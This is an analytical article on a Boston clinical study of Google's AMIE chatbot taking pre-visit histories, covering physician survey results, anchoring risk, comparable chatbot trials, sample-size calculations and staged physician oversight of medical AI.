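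Brodeur and colleagues explain that storing and sending the material took time, and the protocol allowed patients to chat as late as the day of the appointment. PCPs returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of these they said they had no chance to read the material beforehand. The form included a question about why, but the preprint does not give their reasons, so we can't tell how many emails arrived late and how many arrived in time but went unopened. Brodeur and colleagues expect a link to the EHR to speed up delivery. That would fix the delays, but PCPs might still not open the material before the visit.

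For residents' visits, staff sent the transcript to the resident but not to the attending who would oversee the plan, because residents at the practice may report to any of several attendings. The attending would learn what AMIE had found only if the resident passed it on, perhaps without saying where it came from. An attending who has not seen AMIE's list can at least judge the case independently. The nurse practitioners work without direct oversight, so they had no such second opinion.

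The AI supervisors' corrections may not have reached the PCPs. Supervisors made them aloud to the patient, and Brodeur and colleagues do not describe any step for adding them to the transcript. AMIE got the date of one patient's operation wrong, and if nobody added the correction, that patient's PCP received a document with the wrong date. A box for the supervisor's comments at the top of the page would solve this.

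The clinical evaluators graded AMIE's conversations, diagnoses and plans, but not its summaries. The PCP survey did not distinguish between reading the whole transcript and reading only the summary. A PCP in a hurry would probably start with the summary and could miss an important symptom that the summary left out, even if AMIE had asked about that symptom.

### How many visits AMIE helped with

The preprint's abstract says PCPs found AMIE's output "useful with a positive impact on preparedness". This refers to the 33 of 44 surveys (75%) in which PCPs called AMIE very or somewhat helpful in preparing for the visit. Live Well News and Hits Radio report the same result from the journal version.

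The 44 surveys leave out 16 visits for which the PCP had not read the material and 38 for which no survey came back. PCPs reported that AMIE had helped in 55% of the 60 visits with a survey, and in 34% of all 98 visits.

The 75% figure better reflects how PCPs react once they have read the material. The 34% figure is the minimum share of visits in which the whole arrangement, including the emails, helped. The true share could be as high as 72% if AMIE helped in all 38 visits without a survey, but it is probably below 55%, because a PCP who never opened the email had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

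Even the 75% is uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 88%, but it assumes the 44 surveys are independent. Eleven attendings were due to see 62 of the patients, so some attendings probably completed several surveys. At the extreme, if 11 PCPs each gave the same answers on four surveys, there would be only 11 independent opinions, and the interval would widen to roughly 50% to 100%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two.

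The table shows all the multiple-choice answers from PCPs who had read the material.

| Question about AMIE | Favorable or yes | Neutral | Unfavorable or no | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it helpful in preparing for the visit? | 33 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Was it harmless? | 30 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Do you trust the information from the chat? | 28 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| May it have changed what you did at the visit? | 25 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

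The PCPs' four unfavorable answers on helpfulness were all "somewhat unhelpful", and their one unfavorable answer on harm, probably about the mention of cancer, was "somewhat harmful". The 13 neutral answers on harm are hard to interpret because it isn't clear what "neither harmful nor harmless" means.

In 64% of these surveys, PCPs said they trusted AMIE. At least five who found AMIE helpful did not say they trusted it, which may be reasonable because they were about to check the history it had taken.

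In 57% of the surveys, PCPs thought that AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did. The question did not measure whether the change was for the better. A PCP could have answered "definitely yes" whether AMIE led them to ask about a side effect or to order an unnecessary scan.

The survey also included an open-ended question for PCPs about why AMIE was helpful or unhelpful. The question came with three example answers, all favorable: AMIE had helped them focus their questions, made care more efficient, or uncovered information they would otherwise have missed. These examples may have led some PCPs to view AMIE more favorably. Brodeur and colleagues published the counts but not the written explanations, so we don't know what was wrong in the four "somewhat unhelpful" cases.

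### Checking facts instead of gathering them

The ten PCPs who had seen the most study patients said in interviews that AMIE had changed the start of the visit from collecting information to verifying it. A PCP seeing the invented patient with a cough would already know about the lisinopril. The PCP could confirm in the chart when he started it, listen to his chest, and spend the rest of the visit discussing what to take instead.

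The PCPs compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said the summary was often more detailed than a standard intake note. In the United States, third-year students usually work on hospital wards and in clinics, where they often take long, careful histories that a doctor has to check. The AI supervisors made a more generous comparison, to a resident, but they had watched AMIE hold a conversation, while the PCPs had to act on the written result.

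Verifying a history is quicker than taking one, but PCPs, like the supervisors, could easily overlook a question that AMIE never asked.

Some PCPs complained that they had to prepare for the same patient twice because the email did not arrive when they normally got ready for clinic. Brodeur and colleagues think that changes to the workflow could solve this, and cite evidence that good preparation makes visits more efficient. But delivering the transcript faster would not be enough. The summary would need to be in the chart when the PCP opens it to prepare. Otherwise, a PCP might spend four extra minutes reading to save three minutes of questions during the visit.

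AMIE also moved some work to the supervisors, who helped patients log in, and to the patients, who had to type. In interviews, the supervisors still thought collecting histories in advance could save time. They liked AMIE's follow-up questions and how it steered a rambling story back to the important details. But they worried that its long lists of possible diagnoses in complex cases would give a PCP more to read and rule out, and that patients or clinicians might rely on it too much.

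The ten PCPs had the most experience with AMIE, but they were not typical of the clinicians in the study. Residents were due to see only 26 study patients in total, so at least 35 of the 61 participating residents had none. Most of the ten were therefore probably attendings. A resident who received a single transcript had less chance to get used to the format and might have found it less useful. Brodeur and colleagues do not say how many of the ten held each view, so the complaint about preparing twice could have come from two PCPs or from eight.

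### Anchoring on AMIE's list

One danger of relying on AMIE is anchoring, or clinging to the first diagnosis suggested.

Suppose a PCP is considering only two explanations for the man's cough, lisinopril and asthma, and initially gives asthma a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The PCP then hears wheezing, which we'll assume is six times as likely with asthma as with a cough from lisinopril. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of asthma increase sixfold to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance, so the PCP orders a breathing test.

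Suppose the PCP first reads AMIE's list, which has the pill at the top and asthma in fourth place, and lowers the chance of asthma to 5%. The odds start at 1 to 19, and the same wheeze raises them to only 6 to 19, or 24%. If the PCP also plays down the wheeze and treats it as only twice as likely with asthma as without it, the chance is about 10%. A PCP who is sure enough about the pill might not listen to the chest at all.

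AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 56% of cases, so a PCP should take its list into account and may reasonably change their mind after reading it. Anchoring occurs when the PCP gives the list more weight than it deserves, or discounts what the patient then says or what the examination shows. Neither agreement between AMIE and a PCP nor the 57% figure for changed behavior is therefore enough to show whether anchoring occurred.

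The researchers could not detect it because they didn't know what PCPs thought before seeing AMIE's list, or what similar PCPs thought without the list. PCPs recorded their diagnoses in a survey after the visit, when most of those who answered had already read the list, and every patient's PCP was supposed to receive it.

Comparing visits by whether the PCP had read the material would detect only strong anchoring. PCPs who had read it would have to put AMIE's first diagnosis at the top of their own list about 29 percentage points more often than those who hadn't for the difference to be statistically significant. The most informative visits would be the 43 in which AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong, since these would show whether PCPs adopted the wrong diagnosis. If PCPs were as likely to report reading the material for these visits as for the others, only about 19 of the 43 would have a PCP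 known to have read it.

This comparison would also understate AMIE's influence, because every patient had seen the list even if the PCP had not. In the interviews, PCPs praised AMIE's patients for arriving with a coherent story, but part of that coherence could come from patients dropping details that didn't fit. For example, a man who has read that his pill may be causing his cough might talk about the pill and leave out the wheezing that wakes him at night.

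PCPs may also have made the opposite mistake and ignored AMIE when it was right. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians with access to AI often left out its good suggestions. The Boston study can't show which mistake was more common.

A clinic could reduce the risk of anchoring by giving PCPs the history first and the list of diagnoses only after they have noted their own first impression. It might lose little by doing so, because most of the benefits PCPs described in the interviews came from the detailed history and the patients' preparation.

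### Can AMIE improve relationships?

In the title of Google's October announcement, Schaekermann wrote that the study "suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships". This is a cautious claim, and the interviews provide some support for it. PCPs said that they built rapport faster, made decisions more collaboratively and had more of the visit left for advice and treatment. They also said that AMIE's patients seemed to understand their problem better, and to be less anxious about it, than patients who search for their symptoms online and bring in scraps of information that don't fit together.

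A PCP who already knows the history can plausibly type less, look at the patient more and ask what worries them. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam wrote in March that such systems could help by "giving physicians back time with their patients". Some indirect evidence comes from neurosurgery. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which patients reported better interactions after receiving AI-written summaries in plain language. Those patients were given a summary to read, while AMIE's patients answered questions and saw a list of diagnoses.

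The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved the relationship. The PCPs were comparing AMIE's patients with their memories of other patients. AMIE's patients had volunteered, often because they wanted to organize their thoughts before the appointment, and might have arrived well prepared anyway. The debrief with the AI supervisor could also have cleared up their confusion and calmed their fears.

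The researchers did not time the visits either, so PCPs' impression that they had more time for counseling is unconfirmed. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* recounts a randomized trial of another chatbot in China that did time visits. Even if AMIE did shorten the history, a clinic might use the saved minutes to book more patients instead of giving doctors longer to talk with each one.

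The most relevant evidence from patients would be their unpublished answers in the last survey about whether the PCP had seemed well informed and asked thoughtful, concise questions. High scores would be encouraging, but patients who had never used AMIE might have rated the same PCPs just as highly.

Google's title goes further than the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, which leaves to future research the question of how to combine AI with trusted physicians in a way that strengthens the relationship. According to Hits Radio, the researchers also called for studies of patient-clinician communication and doctors' workloads. The title's claim is a reasonable hypothesis for such studies to test.

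Further studies would need to follow patients for longer than one appointment. Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs told Hits Radio that family doctors make diagnoses partly from knowledge they build up over time. The Boston patients saw whichever PCP was available, so some of the rapport that PCPs described was probably with people they had never met before. AMIE may be especially useful when the PCP knows so little about the patient. With a regular doctor, it might help less or even do some harm, because taking a history is one way doctors get to know their patients.

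## Designing the next trial: lessons from other chatbots used in real care

Every patient in the Boston study used AMIE, so nobody knows how their visits would have gone without it. Other teams have tested chatbots with real patients, and two of these studies had a randomly chosen comparison group. The chatbots are now old, but the study designs are still useful for planning a trial of AMIE.

### Three other systems that real patients used

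PreA is a chatbot, built on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, that interviews patients shortly before they see a hospital specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,138 people recruited from waiting rooms at two hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to use PreA alone on a phone, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to the specialist. PreA asked questions for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. People who used it alone did about as well as those who had help. Tao and colleagues describe no physician monitoring the chats, so the main safeguard was the specialist visit straight afterwards.

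The French health insurer Alan already had a chat line where members could ask a doctor medical questions. In autumn 2024 it offered a random half of the eligible patients a chatbot called Mo, built from several companies' LLMs. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) describe three weeks of this trial in *Conversational Medical AI*. A general practitioner (GP) had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and could hide a message or take over the conversation. The GP also wrote to the patient at the end.

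The third system, K Health's software, is not an LLM. It asks patients about 25 questions in a structured chat, combines the answers with the EHR, and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals to a physician, who then sees the patient by video. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared the software's advice with what the physicians did in 461 urgent care visits from the summer of 2024.

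| | AMIE in Boston | PreA | Mo | K Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number analyzed | 98 patients | 2,069 patients | 926 conversations, 298 of them completed with Mo | 461 visits |
| Comparison | PCP's diagnosis and plan for the same patient | Random group without PreA | Random group without the offer of Mo | Physician's decisions at the same visit |
| Physician's role | Watched each chat live | Saw the patient afterwards | Reviewed each message within 15 minutes | Saw the patient afterwards |
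| Diagnosis checked against later records | Yes, after eight weeks | No | No | No |

Mo was answering patients about six months before AMIE's first Boston chat, and the PreA trial began two months before it, so Google's description of the Boston study as "first-of-its-kind" mostly doesn't hold. The narrower claim by Brodeur and colleagues does hold, because none of the other three studies had a dedicated physician supervising each chat in real time. The more useful difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that only the Boston researchers waited to see what the patients turned out to have.

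### Google's follow-up trials

In February 2026, a month before the preprint appeared, Google Research announced a randomized trial with Included Health, an American health care provider. Pending approval by an ethics board, the trial would recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's AI with standard practice in virtual care. Google later wrote that it had launched the study, and in August Palepu and Schaekermann described it as ongoing.

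The announcement gives no sample size, outcomes or details of how physicians will supervise the AI. According to the announcement, the system draws on Google's research into fitness trackers and health searches as well as AMIE, so it may differ a good deal from the Boston version.

A randomized trial is the right next step, but this one will take place in virtual care, where the doctor, like the AI, can't press on a sore knee. If the AI's plans turn out to be as practical as the doctors', that could be because the doctors have lost one of the advantages they had in Boston. A clinic that sees patients in person would still need its own evidence.

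Google's consumer studies are larger but have a different purpose. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people were randomly assigned to talk to one of five experimental agents. *Generative AI pre-visit care tool for Fitbit users* describes a trial that aims to enroll 40,000 users of Google's fitness trackers. The trial mainly assesses usability and what the AI writes, and does not confirm diagnoses. Comparing versions of a chatbot can show which version is best, but not whether any of them is better than no chatbot.

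*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, was scheduled to test an AI intake tool in specialty clinics from December 2025 to April 2026. Its investigators, who include researchers at Cornell University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, planned to study the quality of medical decisions as well as efficiency.

### What to compare AMIE with

The PreA trial shows the weakness of the obvious comparison group, patients who go straight to the appointment. Specialists rated how much the report helped them coordinate care on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. But the report for the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that almost any structured report would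 look useful next to that.

A trial of AMIE could have the same problem. If patients who chat with AMIE have better visits than those who get no preparation, the benefit might come from answering any questions beforehand. A third group that fills in an ordinary questionnaire through the patient portal would test this. If AMIE did no better than the form, a clinic should use the form because it needs no supervisor.

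The next trial could also randomize either people who have agreed to take part or the offer itself. Alan randomized the offer. It offered Mo to 474 patients, and 340 (72%) accepted. Lizée and colleagues emphasize the figure of 81%, which leaves out people who didn't reply in time. The Boston study has no comparable figure. Randomizing the offer shows what would happen to all of a clinic's patients, including those who say no. An American ethics board might insist on consent from everyone first, in which case the trial should at least count the refusals.

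Either way, the analysis should keep patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never finish the chat. In Boston, 40 of the 140 people who agreed by phone did not complete it. Those who finish are probably younger and better organized than those who don't, so comparing only the finishers with everyone in the comparison group would make AMIE look better than it is.

### Which outcomes to measure

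Visit length is the easiest outcome to measure objectively. PreA cut the average consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading its reports, compared with four seconds for the nearly empty ones, so the net saving was about 65 seconds of a doctor's time per patient. But patients' total time rose from 4.4 minutes with the specialist to about 6.7 minutes with PreA and the specialist combined. Basu calls this partly a transfer of work to patients. A trial of AMIE should also measure the time that patients and supervisors spend.

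Shorter visits are not necessarily better, particularly when visits were only four minutes long to begin with. Specialists in the PreA trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not take part. This comparison wasn't randomized, but it suggests that some of the saved time went to seeing more patients rather than to longer conversations. If AMIE is meant to leave more time for advice, a trial could record visits and time the advice separately.

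Neither randomized study measured missed diagnoses, which matter more than the outcomes they did measure. AMIE's 90% accuracy in Boston can't fill that gap, because people can still make the wrong decision when given a good list of possible diagnoses. Bean and colleagues found that LLMs working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of their test scenarios, but members of the public using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%. PCPs would surely use a list better than the public did, but a trial should still score the diagnosis made at the visit.

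Researchers could reasonably define a missed diagnosis as a condition that the PCP did not suspect at the visit but that a later test, specialist or emergency department found. However, if AMIE's long lists lead PCPs to order more follow-up tests, those tests will find more missed conditions and make the AMIE group look worse, even if its doctors missed no more conditions than the other group's. To limit this bias, researchers could contact every patient in both groups after eight weeks, ask the same questions, and offer the same checks to anyone who is still ill.

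The next trial also needs to measure unnecessary tests, since AMIE's Boston plans were less cost-effective than the PCPs'. To assess harm, Basu wants trials to define error measures in advance, including how often the chatbot omits an important finding, makes one up, or anchors the physician on a wrong idea.

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists were copying PreA. They trained a program to tell whether a clinical note came from a visit with PreA or without it, and it did little better than chance. This is mildly reassuring, but Basu considers it weaker evidence than a direct record of which chatbot suggestions doctors accept or reject. A specialist who adopts one wrong diagnosis in 50 could easily write notes that look normal on average.

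### How many patients

Suppose that PCPs miss the diagnosis in 10% of visits without AMIE, and that AMIE would halve this to 5%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that a real difference of this size would produce a significant result in 80% of such trials. Here,

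*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

so the trial needs about 860 patients in two groups. The table applies the same threshold and power to other outcomes. All the starting rates are assumptions, and the first row also assumes that visit lengths have a standard deviation of eight minutes.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Visit length | 2 minutes shorter | About 250 |
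| Missed diagnoses | 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| Visits with an unnecessary test | 15% to 20% | About 900 |
| Serious harm | 1% to 0.5% | About 4,700 |

A trial only large enough to detect a change in visit length would therefore be far too small to study serious harm. The PreA trial, with about 690 patients per group, could have detected the change in missed diagnoses if it had measured them.

These numbers are also optimistic, because they hold only if PCPs read what AMIE sends. In Boston, they had read it for only 44 of the 60 visits with a survey. If AMIE helps only when the PCP reads its output, and the same share do so in the next trial, missed diagnoses would fall from 10% to about 6.3% instead of 5%. Detecting this smaller drop would take about 870 patients per group, twice as many. Fixing the delivery of the summaries before the trial would probably be much cheaper than recruiting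 the extra patients.

The trial would also need to be bigger if it randomized PCPs instead of patients. One reason to do this is that a PCP who has read many of AMIE's histories might start asking other patients better questions, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But patients of the same PCP tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per PCP and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 20 patients per PCP and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, and the trial would need about 595 patients instead of 430.

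### Several sites and independent raters

At the Boston clinic's pace of 100 completed chats in eight months, one clinic would need almost six years to recruit 860 patients. Ten clinics recruiting at the same rate could do it in about seven months. They would also show whether AMIE works outside a teaching hospital. Basu cites a review that found 63% of randomized trials of AI in clinical practice took place at a single site.

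The K Health study illustrates why the choice of raters matters. Physician raters judged the software's advice to be optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions in 67%. They rated 2.8% of the software's advice and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. But the raters knew which recommendations came from the software, K Health paid for the study, and some of the raters were its employees. They also had no later records to check whether the software or the physician had been right.

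Even experienced physicians often disagreed when scoring the same case. Two of them read each case, and a third joined if their scores for either the software or the physician differed by more than one step on a four-point scale, which happened in 116 of 284 cases (41%). A trial of AMIE should therefore publish the raters' original scores, before any discussion or averaging.

In the other studies, too, the raters weren't fully independent. The GPs who graded Mo also supervised it. Tao and colleagues hid the source of PreA's reports from their raters, but the same panel had already graded the chatbot in simulations. For AMIE, physicians from hospitals outside the trial could judge whether the PCP had missed something. They would read each patient's chart with every mention of AMIE removed, so that they wouldn't know the patient's group.

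This would take a long time, since the K Health raters spent about 20 minutes on each case. Zeltzer and colleagues saved time by reviewing every case in which the software and the physician disagreed but only a random third of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full sample. A trial of AMIE could do the same by reading every chart in which the diagnosis later changed and a sample of the others.

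### From one physician per chat to spot checks

Because a physician watches every chat from start to finish, AMIE probably uses more of doctors' time than it saves. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare this supervision to the close supervision of clinicians in training. Trainees are given more independence as they gain experience, and AMIE could be too.

The simplest schedule would use fixed numbers of patients. If a clinic let an AI prescribe acne creams, for example, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

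Fixed numbers are easy to enforce, but they can't rule out rare mistakes. A hundred patients without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but AMIE's patients could have almost anything, so AMIE would need much larger numbers. Alan moved Mo from its own employees to a small share of members and then to half of them, and each stage lasted until Mo had met set targets for safety and stability. A schedule for AMIE could require both a minimum number of chats and meeting targets like these.

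| Physician's role | Evidence needed before starting |
|---|---|
| Watches one chat live | Good results with actors |
| Follows several chats, with automatic alerts | Alerts catch nearly all the chats in which live supervisors step in |
| Reviews each chat before the patient sees a diagnosis | AMIE sends emergencies to a human at once; reviewers catch most planted mistakes |
| Reads a sample of chats | A large randomized trial finds no increase in missed diagnoses or harm |

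AMIE is at the first step. To prepare for the second, researchers could run the alerts silently while supervisors still watched every chat. Supervisors corrected or added to about 6% of the Boston chats, so 1,000 chats would give about 60 interventions. If the alerts caught all 60, we could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of such cases. The alerts shouldn't depend on AMIE's confidence in its diagnosis, which was a poor guide in Boston. K Health's software instead estimates the chance that a patient needs an emergency department and withholds its other advice when the need is unclear, as it did in 133 of 639 visits with complete records.

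Mo's supervision was lighter than it sounds, because many chats could have finished before the 15-minute deadline for reviewing the first message. Mo usually replied within seconds and patients in about a minute, and a completed chat contained only about four of Mo's messages. The GPs hid three of 1,265 messages, but patients might already have read them. Nobody was harmed, though GPs flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

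The third step avoids this problem by holding back the diagnosis until a physician has reviewed it. Google has tried this only with actors, in the g-AMIE study, which Google Research summarizes in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*. In that study, the physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better. Before a clinic relies on such reviews, researchers could plant mistakes in some transcripts and count how many the reviewers find. They could also send in unannounced actors pretending to have emergencies, such as heart attacks, that can't wait for a review the next morning.

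Reading a sample of chats is the cheapest form of oversight and the easiest to overrate, because a sample can miss rare mistakes. Suppose a clinic has 200 chats a week and a physician reads 20 of them at random. If one chat in 100 contains a serious mistake, a week's sample has only an 18% chance of including one, rising to 87% over ten weeks. If the mistake occurs in one chat in 1,000, the chance is still only 18% after ten weeks. The physician should therefore also read every chat that is followed by a complaint, an emergency visit or a changed diagnosis.

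A new model would weaken the evidence for all these steps. Tao and colleagues froze PreA before they enrolled anyone, and Basu argues that results like theirs apply only to the version tested. When Google replaces the model behind AMIE, a clinic should go back at least one step until the new version has repeated the old one's results.
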